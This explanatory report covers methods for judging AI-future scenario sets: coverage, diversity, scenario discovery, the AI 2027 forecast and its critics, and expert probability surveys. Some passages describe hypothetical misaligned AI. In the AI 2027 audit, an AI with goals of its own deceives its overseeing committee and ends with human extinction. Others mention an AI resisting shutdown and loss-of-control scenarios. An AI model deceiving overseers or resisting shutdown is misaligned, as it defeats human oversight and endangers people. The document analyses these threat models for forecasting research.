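Scenario 6 has "no" for every parameter. Each parameter is "yes" in three of the other five scenarios, and no two parameters are "yes" in the same three. For any two parameters, these groups of three share at least one scenario, which supplies "yes, yes". Because the groups differ, each also has a scenario that the other lacks, which supplies "yes, no" and "no, yes". Scenario 6 supplies "no, no".

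The table does not apply CFG's exclusion rules, and two of its scenarios break them. Scenario 4, for example, has open weights without adequate guardrails. The rules forbid 3 of the 144 pairs outright. If every scenario must follow the rules, covering the remaining 141 pairs takes seven scenarios instead of six. CFG published ten endings, which would have been more than enough to cover them.

Parameters with more values take more scenarios to cover. The UK government's 2026 set scores most of its six parameters from 1 to 5. Two such parameters have 25 pairs of values, so full pairwise coverage would take at least 25 scenarios. A coarser test is to treat scores of 3 or more as high and the rest as low, which leaves 60 pairs across all six parameters. The five published scenarios cover 48 of them.

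Some of the 12 missing pairs may be impossible, such as high labour displacement with low adoption of AI. But the set also has no scenario with both high displacement and high global cooperation. In the three scenarios where displacement scores at least 3, cooperation scores 1 or 2. A department therefore can't use the set to examine whether an international agreement on AI would survive mass unemployment in the countries that signed it. If only scores of 4 and 5 count as high, the set covers 47 pairs instead of 48 and still lacks the pair of high displacement and high cooperation.

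A set of scenarios can cover every pair of parameter values and still miss combinations of three. The nine parameters have 672 triples of values, and six scenarios can contain at most 504 of them. Covering all the triples takes twelve scenarios. A plan that fails only when open weights, poor guardrails and rivalry coincide might therefore pass a test against a set that covers every pair.

### Scenarios that are far apart

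Another approach is to choose scenarios that differ on as many parameters as possible. The distance between two scenarios is the number of parameters on which they differ, and a computer can search for the set with the largest distances. *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) presents a method of this kind for the hundreds or thousands of combinations that can remain after morphological analysis. CGIAR, an agricultural research partnership, used the method for regional scenarios about food security and environmental change.

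The result depends on how the analyst defines distance. Any two scenarios in the UK set differ on at least five of the six parameters, so by a simple count the set is almost as diverse as possible. But Transformation Economy and Take-Off differ by only one point on three of the five parameters on which they differ. A simple count treats the difference between 4 and 5 the same as the difference between 1 and 5, and it gives every parameter the same weight. Lord and colleagues designed their method to choose sets that remain diverse even if people disagree about the parameters or what counts as different.

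The average distance between scenarios can also mislead. In the table of six scenarios above, any two scenarios differ on five or six parameters, and the average is 5.4. A set with three scenarios that have "yes" everywhere and three that have "no" everywhere has the same average, because nine of its 15 pairs differ on all nine parameters and the other six pairs are identical (9 × 9 ÷ 15 = 5.4). Yet this second set contains only two different futures, while the set in the table covers every pair of values. The smallest distance between any two scenarios does distinguish the sets, since it is 5 in the first and 0 in the second.

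Researchers have mostly applied these measures to environmental scenarios. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg) found that the storylines behind the UN climate panel's emissions scenarios could have been more diverse. A later study of six global sets, *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024), found relatively good diversity. It also found a trade-off in adding scenarios, which can cover more of the possible futures but can also make the set more repetitive.

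Distance does not measure whether a scenario is believable or useful. The two scenarios farthest apart are always exact opposites, and both may be absurd. An analyst can guard against this by removing inconsistent combinations before measuring distances, though any mistake in that step carries over to the final set.

### The futures in which a plan fails

Neither measure depends on what the reader has to decide. *Thinking inside the box* (Bryant and Lempert, 2010) describes scenario discovery, a method for finding the conditions in which a plan fails. The analyst simulates the plan in many possible futures, marks the failures, and uses an algorithm to find a set of parameter ranges that contains many of them. That set becomes a scenario, such as "firms automate more than 4% of jobs a year, and retraining takes longer than nine months".

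Coverage and density measure how good a region is. Coverage, in this method, is the share of all failures that lie inside the region. Density is the share of the futures inside the region that are failures. Suppose a labour ministry simulates a retraining programme in 1,000 futures and the programme fails in 200. If the region above contains 250 futures, 150 of them failures, its coverage is 75% (150 of 200) and its density is 60% (150 of 250).

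- Coverage = 150 ÷ 200 = 75%
- Density = 150 ÷ 250 = 60%

Overall, 20% of the futures are failures. The rate is 60% inside the region, while outside it 50 of the remaining 750 futures fail, or about 7%. The two conditions therefore explain much of the failure, but a quarter of the failures happen for some other reason and need a second scenario.

A narrower region might contain 80 futures, of which 76 are failures. Its density would be 95%, but its coverage would be only 38%. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, adds a third aim, interpretability, which he measures by the number of parameters that the region restricts. A scenario that restricts fewer parameters is easier to explain to a minister. He points out that the usual algorithm mainly increases density and leaves coverage and interpretability for later. It starts with all the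 futures and repeatedly cuts a thin slice from the edge of one parameter's range, so that failures make up a growing share of what remains.

EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* works through an example using the settings from Bryant and Lempert's paper on US renewable energy policy. Of 882 simulated cases, 89 were of interest. The first region contained 45 cases, all of interest, so its density was 100% and its coverage was 51% (45 of the 89). However, the region restricted six parameters, and few people could keep six conditions in mind while discussing a policy.

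These percentages are shares of the simulated futures, not probabilities. Analysts often spread their simulated futures evenly across each parameter's range because they don't know which values are likely. If the ministry had simulated more futures with fast automation, the programme would probably have failed more often. A density of 60% means that the programme fails in 60% of the futures sampled from that region, however likely the real future is to lie there.

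The method also needs a trusted simulation. A ministry could build a reasonable model of how many people lose their jobs at a given rate of automation. But a model of how a misaligned AI would respond to an attempt to shut it down would consist mostly of guesses, and the algorithm would find patterns in those guesses. Scenario discovery is therefore better suited to studying the effects of AI on jobs or electricity demand than to studying an AI takeover.

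Scenarios can be chosen both because the plan fails in them and for their distance from one another. Using only failure can produce several versions of one disaster, and using only distance can produce futures that don't affect the decision. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) proposes an optimisation that takes both into account. A ministry using this method would have to repeat the selection whenever it changed the plan, because a new plan fails in different futures.

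### Every outcome that a model can reach

Polyscene, the program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, returns a scenario for every outcome that a model can reach within a limited number of events, rather than sampling outcomes. The analyst describes the starting situation and lists the possible events, including what each requires and changes. The program then searches for sequences of events that meet formal versions of the five usual criteria.

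| Criterion | What Polyscene requires |
|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Every state along the way obeys the analyst's rules about what can't be true together |
| Plausibility | Each actor's move serves its aims, answers a move against it or prepares for such a move, and the events are causally connected |
| Relevance | Something the organisation cares about ends up different from how it began |
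| Challenge | At least one parameter ends with a value the organisation didn't expect |
| Differentiation | No two scenarios end with the same parameter values |

In a simplified version of Shell's oil exercise, the model allows 14 sequences of up to three events, including one with no events. Only two meet all the criteria. In one rejected sequence, a war breaks out, the oil cartel splits and the economy grows. Polyscene rejects it because nobody reacts to the war, although many real events have no notable consequences. The relevance rule is also strict. If a crisis empties a factory's warehouse and the stock later recovers fully, the sequence counts as irrelevant because the stock ends at the level where it started.

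Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on wars and shipping disruptions. Neither case is about AI, but in both the program's results can be compared with what happened. The first case covers wars between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States from 1 January 2021. Each of the 15 pairs of countries can be at war or not, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes. The model has 65 types of event, such as threats, sanctions and ceasefires. A script set the starting relationships mostly from a database of the previous week's news and tables of facts such as borders and alliances.

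With a limit of five events, Polyscene found eight outcomes. Five pairs of countries were at war in at least one of them: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, Iran and the United States, Iran and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States. The first three pairs had fought by 1 January 2026. None of the ten pairs that were at peace in all eight outcomes had fought by then.

The starting data already described seven of the 15 pairs as hostile or tense, and those seven include all three wars. The search narrowed the seven to five by removing China with the United States and Russia with Israel. That is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than a comparison with chance suggests, since five pairs picked at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. Abdelwahed and colleagues also wrote the model after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration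 rather than a standalone test.

The set covered combinations of conflicts less well. It included Iran's conflicts with Israel and the United States together, but no scenario combined either with the war in Ukraine, although both coincided with that war in June 2025. A scenario often needs more than five events to include two wars. With a limit of seven events, Polyscene found 11 outcomes, including one with wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and the United States. Some scenarios also reached their outcomes in odd ways. In the one that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for support, whereas in reality Iran supplied Russia with drones.

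The shipping case covers the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore and the Strait of Hormuz, again from January 2021. Its parameters are whether the route is closed, whether ships divert and whether a manufacturer has to stop a production line. Polyscene found the same three outcomes for each route: a closure, a diversion, and both.

| Route | What happened by 1 January 2026 | In the set? |
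|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal | The *Ever Given* blocked the canal in March 2021 and some ships diverted | Yes, but not counted, because the team had used this event to set its thresholds |
| Suez Canal | Container ships avoided the Red Sea from December 2023 | Yes |
| Suez Canal | Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants in January 2024 | No |
| Panama Canal | One Maersk service moved its cargo by rail during a drought | The diversion, but not its cause or the railway |
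| Baltimore | A ship hit a bridge in March 2024, closing the port and diverting ships | Yes |
| Strait of Hormuz | None of the three outcomes | |

Because the program gave the same list for every route, its successes show little about whether it can tell routes apart. The factory stoppages were the most serious miss, since the model was meant to help a manufacturer. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock, which takes more than five events. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that the program could find a stoppage with a higher event limit, but their runs with six and seven events still found only three outcomes for Suez.

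The Panama case is different because no limit would have helped. The model had no railway, so the program sent the ships around South America. Abdelwahed and colleagues found it easier to model wars because political scientists already had a standard list of event types. For shipping, they had to assemble a list from five sources. Anyone using Polyscene on AI would probably have to do the same, and could easily leave out an event that turned out to matter.

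### Parameters that nobody chose

All these methods measure coverage only of the parameters and events that somebody put in, as the missing railway illustrates. The six scenarios in the table cover 100% of the pairs formed by CFG's nine parameters. If public backlash, which CFG left out, were added as a tenth parameter, there would be 180 pairs, and the same six scenarios as written would cover 144 of them, or 80%.

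This problem is common outside AI too. Trutnevyte, Guivarch and colleagues (2016), in *Reinvigorating the Scenario Technique to Expand Uncertainty Consideration*, write that the great majority of climate and energy studies with a handful of scenarios capture just a subset of the uncertainties. In the AI example, the gap is harder to notice than to fix. Setting backlash to "yes" in scenarios 2, 4 and 5 and "no" in the rest restores full pairwise coverage without adding a scenario.

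One way to find missing parameters is to ask more kinds of people. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) collected stories from 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators in the European Union. Each participant wrote about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news environment within five years. Kieslich and colleagues objected that most assessments of AI's effects rely on experts or published research, so they gave participants no list of possible harms and asked them to draw on their own experience. A local reporter, for example, may know how a newsroom checks a photograph, which an AI researcher might never think to include in a scenario.

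This only partly solves the problem, because the organisers still shape the answers. Kieslich and colleagues asked only about negative effects, in English, and gave everyone the same short introduction to what generative AI could and couldn't do. Somebody then has to turn the stories into parameters, and may discard a detail that doesn't seem to fit. People outside the field also read much of the same news about AI, so a hundred participants may all describe the same popular fear.

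An evaluator can roughly estimate how many uncertainties are still missing by asking two groups to list them separately and counting the overlap, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one group lists 20 uncertainties, another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second group found half of what the first group found. If it also found half of all the uncertainties, the total is about 30. The two groups have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. This estimate assumes that the groups think independently. Two panels of AI researchers who have read the same scenarios will have similar lists, and the estimate will be too low. A panel of researchers and a panel of nurses would give a better estimate.

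## Does the chain of events in each scenario hold up?

Adding a missing parameter improves a set's coverage, but it doesn't make the scenarios more believable. Each scenario also has to be sound, meaning that every step follows from what came before and rests on evidence or a stated assumption. A scenario can be consistent without being sound. Suppose that in 2028 an American company automates AI research, the US government takes over the company, and every other country then gives up its advanced AI projects. These events don't contradict one another, and the world they lead to could exist. But the scenario gives the other countries no reason to stop, and the takeover might well make them work harder.

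A scenario can be sound even if some of its steps are unlikely. An author can assume that the other countries stop, as long as readers can see that this is an assumption. Readers can then reject the assumption or work out what would happen without it.

### A step-by-step audit

An evaluator first lists the steps that a scenario's ending depends on, leaving out descriptive detail. The evaluator then marks whether each step rests on observed evidence, a model's output or an assumption, which is the author's own judgement. A model's output is only as good as the model's inputs and equations. Next, the evaluator checks that the people, companies and governments in the scenario have reasons for what they do. Finally, the evaluator changes the weakest step to see how much of the scenario still holds.

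*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) suits this kind of audit because its stated goal is predictive accuracy and it comes with five research supplements. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote it one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. The final story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In the "race" ending, AI kills everyone, while the "slowdown" ending is more hopeful. These are the main steps leading to the race ending.

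| Step | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| AI companies build much larger data centres, and AI starts to automate coding | Evidence: past trends, extended forward |
| China steals OpenBrain's leading model | Assumption, with a supplement on security |
| In March 2027, AI becomes a "superhuman coder" | Output of a timelines model |
| AI speeds up AI research until superintelligence arrives before the end of 2027 | Output of a takeoff model |
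| The leading AI turns out to have goals of its own | Assumption, with a supplement on AI goals |
| A small committee decides to keep using it | Assumption about the actors |

The committee's decision to carry on looks like the strangest step, because its members have seen signs that the AI is deceiving them. They need a good reason, and in the story they have one, since China is close behind and OpenBrain could lose its lead if it paused. But China is close behind partly because it stole the model. If OpenBrain had prevented the theft, the committee would have had more time and a weaker reason to take the risk. An evaluator who doubts the theft should therefore also doubt the decision, although the two events are months apart.

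### A curve that reaches infinity

Most published criticism of *AI 2027* concerns the superhuman coder, an AI that can do the coding work of AI researchers 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The forecasters used two timelines models to predict when it would arrive. The simpler one starts from METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability. In early 2025 that length was about 15 minutes, and the forecasters estimated that it would double in the next 4.5 months. Each then chose the task length that would indicate a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Eli Lifland chose 10 years.

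Ten doublings turn 15 minutes into 15 × 2¹⁰ = 15,360 minutes, or 256 hours, which is about 1.5 months of full-time work. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, ten take 45 months. In the "superexponential" version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so ten take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 29 months. The forecasters gave each version roughly a 40% probability. They also shortened the time in both versions to account for AI's growing help with AI research.

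In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) pointed out that the superexponential curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whether the starting time horizon is 15 minutes or a nanosecond. This is because the doubling times 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … never add up to more than 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. When a Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the forecasters' code, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026, so the most likely date can't depend much on what AI could do in 2025.

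An audit would therefore find that the superhuman coder, though a model's output, depends mostly on an assumption about the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave reasons for this assumption. They thought, for instance, that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks, because long projects need few skills that one-week projects don't. titotal doubted this, since AI learns from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks. Another of the forecasters' reasons, that companies now release models sooner after training them, counted against the assumption, and Lifland agreed to remove it.

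METR had only 11 data points, too few to determine which curve they follow. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fitted closely. In one, the length of task an AI can complete reached infinity by 2030, while in the other it reached only a few months of work. With six curves and a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points, titotal could predict a superhuman coder in less than a year, in ten years or never.

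A forecasting model can often be checked by running it backwards. When titotal did this, the forecasters' equation for how much AI helps with research implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect was between 3% and 30%.

The forecasters preferred their second model, which starts with an estimate of when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. In their write-up they fitted a curve to past scores, but titotal found that the code never used it and instead used each forecaster's personal estimate. Lifland said the curve had informed those estimates, though they differed from it a good deal. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the word because one of the write-up's tables did list the estimates. Anyone who had marked this step as evidence would have to change it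 to an assumption.

### What the criticism did and didn't change

Lifland and Kokotajlo offered titotal a $500 bounty, promised to fix most of the mistakes and kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They published a longer defence, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, through their organisation, the AI Futures Project. In it, they argue that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. They also compare their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan.

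This is a reasonable defence of building a model, but it doesn't justify giving that particular curve 40%. The criticism by titotal removed much of the support for a date, but it doesn't show that superhuman coders will come late, because a badly supported step can still turn out to be true.

Varying the weak steps would have shown readers how much the result depended on them. In Lifland's version of the second model, removing AI's help with research delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by four years. The model's median was December 2028, but Lifland's own was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes he hadn't found.

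A four-year delay would change the story's events as well as its dates. By 2031 China might make enough good chips of its own, a different president would be in office, and OpenBrain might not be the leader. The committee would then face a different decision, and the author would have to rewrite those steps.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions routinely challenge the assumptions of influential AI forecasting models and test how much the results depend on them. In this case, a physicist did that work in their spare time, two months after the story went viral.

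### New models and new dates

The forecasters have since replaced the original model, changed their dates several times, and changed the milestone. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a more demanding milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

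| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 is the most likely year, but medians are somewhat later |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters expect it in 2027 |

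The April change appears in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August, the forecasters had acknowledged some of the problems with task lengths. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear what task length an automated coder needs, and that disagreement about the shape of the curve can lead to vastly different predictions. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they prefer, based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

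Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2× in August 2026 and that an automated coder would need 20×. He also estimated that the extra speed, uplift minus one, was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. If uplift was only 1.2×, the extra speed would have to grow from 0.2 to 19, which would take until about May 2029. If the doubling time was 3.5 months, as adjusted surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the date would be November 2027. Either change moves the date by a year or less. This is a clear improvement on a curve whose shape could move the date by decades, but the method now depends on how much faster engineers think they work.

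All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs.

The August update also added a step that the takeoff model had left out. A better training method has no effect on an AI's abilities until somebody trains a model with it, and training takes time. Adding this step made takeoff somewhat slower. An evaluator who examined only the steps already in the model would have missed the omission, so it helps to ask people who do the work what has to happen between one step and the next.

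### The November update

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report estimating that AI research inside Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Five days after METR's report, they published the new forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

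Their August model had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three. They concluded that the model was wrong but couldn't say where. They kept using it, discarded every simulated future that didn't match the 1.7 speedup, and got a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. This works if the equations are right and only the inputs were off. Their simpler extrapolations, which give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, may deserve more trust, because the surprise is also a reason to doubt the equations.

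The new forecast is also a chain of events, and critics have challenged most of its steps. The first step is the acceleration at Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the evidence behind this step.

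Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts the acceleration but doubts that AI caused most of it. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR didn't rule this out as a major cause. He also doubts the staff polls, in which reported uplift reached 12×. He calculates that even at 7×, Anthropic would do better to fire 98% of its researchers than to give up its best models. Researchers at OpenAI said they would give up about 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest AI, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3×. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI asked about the newest AI versus an older model rather than versus none, but that can't explain the whole gap between 1.3× and 12×.

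Tadepalli also objects to the last link, in which an AI that excels at AI research becomes one that beats experts at almost everything. AI might need data from hospitals, factories or courts that research inside an AI company can't produce. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives no reason to think this link has become stronger.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, AI completed real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer. A constant 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so it would delay the original forecast without invalidating it. Task lengths inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* projected, which is a more serious problem. This slower growth weakens the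 original model more than the November forecast, which depends mainly on the pace of research.

The dispute is now largely about how large the update should be. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees with its direction but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that progress on the quantities *AI 2027* predicted had run at roughly 65% of the story's pace, or 75% on later data.

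### Ten steps at 90%

A scenario can also be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If it has ten steps and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. Lowering one step's chance to 50% reduces the overall chance to 19%.

Adding detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable. Readers still tend to find a detailed scenario more likely, because detail makes a story easier to imagine. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, although every future with both events is also a future with a suspension.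 Similarly, a reader may find an AI takeover in a named data centre with an opening date more likely than an AI takeover of any kind.

The 35% figure is correct if each 90% is the chance of a step *given that all the earlier ones have happened*. If the 90% figures are separate estimates, multiplying them is right only when the steps are independent, and in AI scenarios they often aren't. If AI automates coding early, for example, AI research probably also speeds up. With separate estimates, the chance of the whole scenario could be anywhere from zero, if each of the ten steps fails in a different tenth of possible futures, to 90%, if the steps either all happen or all fail.

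A critic can also misuse the multiplication by splitting steps. If one 90% step becomes two and each gets 90%, their combined chance falls to 81%, even though the scenario hasn't changed. The two smaller steps should get about 95% each, which keeps the combined chance near 90%. Before multiplying, an evaluator should also check which steps the outcome needs. The race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, might still happen if China caught up without stealing anything.

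The usual reply is that many routes can lead to a dangerous outcome. If four independent routes each have a 35% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.65⁴ ≈ 82%. Refuting one story, or showing that it is unlikely, may therefore do little to establish that its ending is unlikely.

But the routes are rarely independent. Suppose all four need AI to automate research, which has a 50% chance, and each then has an independent 70% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 35% chance, but the chance of at least one succeeding is 0.5 × (1 − 0.3⁴) ≈ 50%. If the four routes always succeed or fail together, it falls to 35%. An evaluator should therefore look for steps that several routes share. These are also the best steps to audit closely, since a mistake in one affects every route that uses it.

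### How concrete does a scenario have to be?

Adding detail to a scenario makes it less probable, but without detail readers have little to check. titotal could find the problem with the curve only because the forecasters had published their numbers and code. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, had to decide how much detail was enough when they reviewed 130 works for scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

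They counted a passage as a scenario if it described in detail the events that led to the outcome, or gave a detailed logical argument for how AI could cause it. Forty scenarios met this standard and at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. To be concrete enough to compare, a scenario also had to describe its outcome in enough detail for the team to estimate the economic damage, either by borrowing an estimate for a very similar event or by making a rough calculation. Only 12 of the 40 did, including two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and four human extinctions.

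This test works for comparing how bad the outcomes are, but it does little to show whether a scenario is sound, because it measures the outcome and not the events leading to it. Stix and colleagues say they focused on outcomes because most scenarios had several cascading mechanisms, which they found largely impossible to separate or estimate consistently. They also note that extinction passes easily, since its cost is simple to calculate. A careful account of people gradually losing influence to AI might fail because nobody can estimate the cost of that loss.

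To check whether a scenario's chain of events holds up, readers need detail about how each step happens. "China steals the model" is hard to assess, but a security engineer can judge "a spy with an employee's password copies the model over several days without setting off an alarm". The more specific version is less likely to come true exactly as written, but it shows much more clearly what would have to go wrong for the theft to succeed.

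Role-play is one way to test the steps that depend on what governments and companies decide, which engineers can't judge. In exercises such as Intelligence Rising, participants play the governments and companies competing to build advanced AI and pursue their aims. Kokotajlo and colleagues also used war games when they wrote *AI 2027*. If a scenario depends on a government standing by while a company automates its research, its author may find that the person playing the president won't allow it. Reviewers can also find this kind of weakness by reading, as when outside experts questioned whether the Centre for Future Generations' arms race scenario had to end in acute conflict.

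Suppose ten groups role-play the committee's decision from *AI 2027*, and eight of them stop using the suspect AI. The author would then have to explain why the real committee would keep using it, and could ask the two groups that did for their reasons. But the result wouldn't show that a real committee has an 80% chance of stopping, because the players risk nothing, may have read the story and probably know more about misaligned AI than most officials do. The exercise also can't test the technical steps, because the organisers decide in advance how fast AI improves and whether it has goals of its own.

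## Can probabilities be put on the scenarios?

Role-playing exercises can't show how often a real committee would switch off a suspect AI, because there is no record of a committee facing that choice. When there are records of similar cases, they give a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in those cases. For example, an insurer estimates the chance that a house will burn down next year by counting fires in similar houses. There have been no earlier AI takeoffs to count, and the nearest comparisons, such as the industrial revolution or the atomic bomb, differ from AI in ways that may matter a great deal.

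### Which past cases count?

Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class, and choosing a different class can lead to a completely different probability. For the OECD's scenario in which AI progress stalls by 2030, one reasonable class is earlier AI booms. The first ran from 1956 to about 1974 and the second from about 1980 to 1987, and both ended in an "AI winter", when results disappointed and funders withdrew. If the present boom began in 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests, it will be 18 years old in 2030. Neither earlier boom lasted longer than that, so the base rate of a stall by 2030 is 2 out of 2.

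Two cases are too few to justify a probability of 100%. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary case of each kind, which gives (2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 75%.

Single years are another reasonable reference class. AI has had 14 of them since 2012, and progress stalled in none. By the same rule, after n years without a stall, the chance of another m years without one is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). For four more years that is 15 ÷ 19, or 79%, so the chance of a stall by 2030 is 21%.

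Both classes have obvious faults. Only one of the two earlier booms lasted as long as the present one already has, and both depended on far less money. Counting years is no better, because a boom looks healthy every year until the one in which it ends. Averaging the two answers gives 48%, which neither class supports.

Past data are more helpful for narrower questions. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for example, charted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the trend. Their 1995 textbook correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020). "Takeoff" has neither the single measure of skill nor the thirty years of data that chess had.

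People also disagree about the right reference class without noticing it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), most economists expected US growth to stay close to its recent rate, and their reasons included historical base rates and the slow spread of earlier general-purpose technologies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind compares AI with the industrial revolution instead, and has said it will be ten times bigger and perhaps ten times faster.

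### What experts' numbers depend on

Without a base rate, forecasters usually ask experts, whose answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. When the question was about every occupation, the time for a 50% chance was about 120 years. An occupation is a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date shouldn't be later than the first.

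In the 2023 survey, the median date for all occupations (2116) was still 69 years later than the date for all tasks (2047), according to Sarma and colleagues. They write that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Even with the same definition, the framing could move the date by 10 to 15 years, for example when respondents were asked for the probability by a given year instead of the year by which the probability reaches 50%. A change of wording could therefore matter about as much as the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

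Forecasts are also easily quoted without their conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert on its panel gave 2050 as the date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert considered that 80% likely. Together, these answers give a chance of roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050. The question was also about when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

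Experts and forecasters can still disagree after long discussion. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on earlier questions) and 89 experts debated for four months. A post by the institute and Rose Hadshar explains that the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. The groups still didn't converge, and at the end the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

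Some of the tournament's near-term questions now have answers. Experts had given an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. The experts' forecast was closer, but that doesn't mean they are right about extinction. The institute found no clear connection between forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

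Experts and superforecasters now agree more closely on some questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. That threshold is far below extinction, so these forecasts don't settle the tournament's disagreement.

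A different panel seems much more worried. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a June 2026 MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%. The institute's experts gave their much smaller event a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happened at all, which implies a probability of about 0.62 × 0.25 = 16%.

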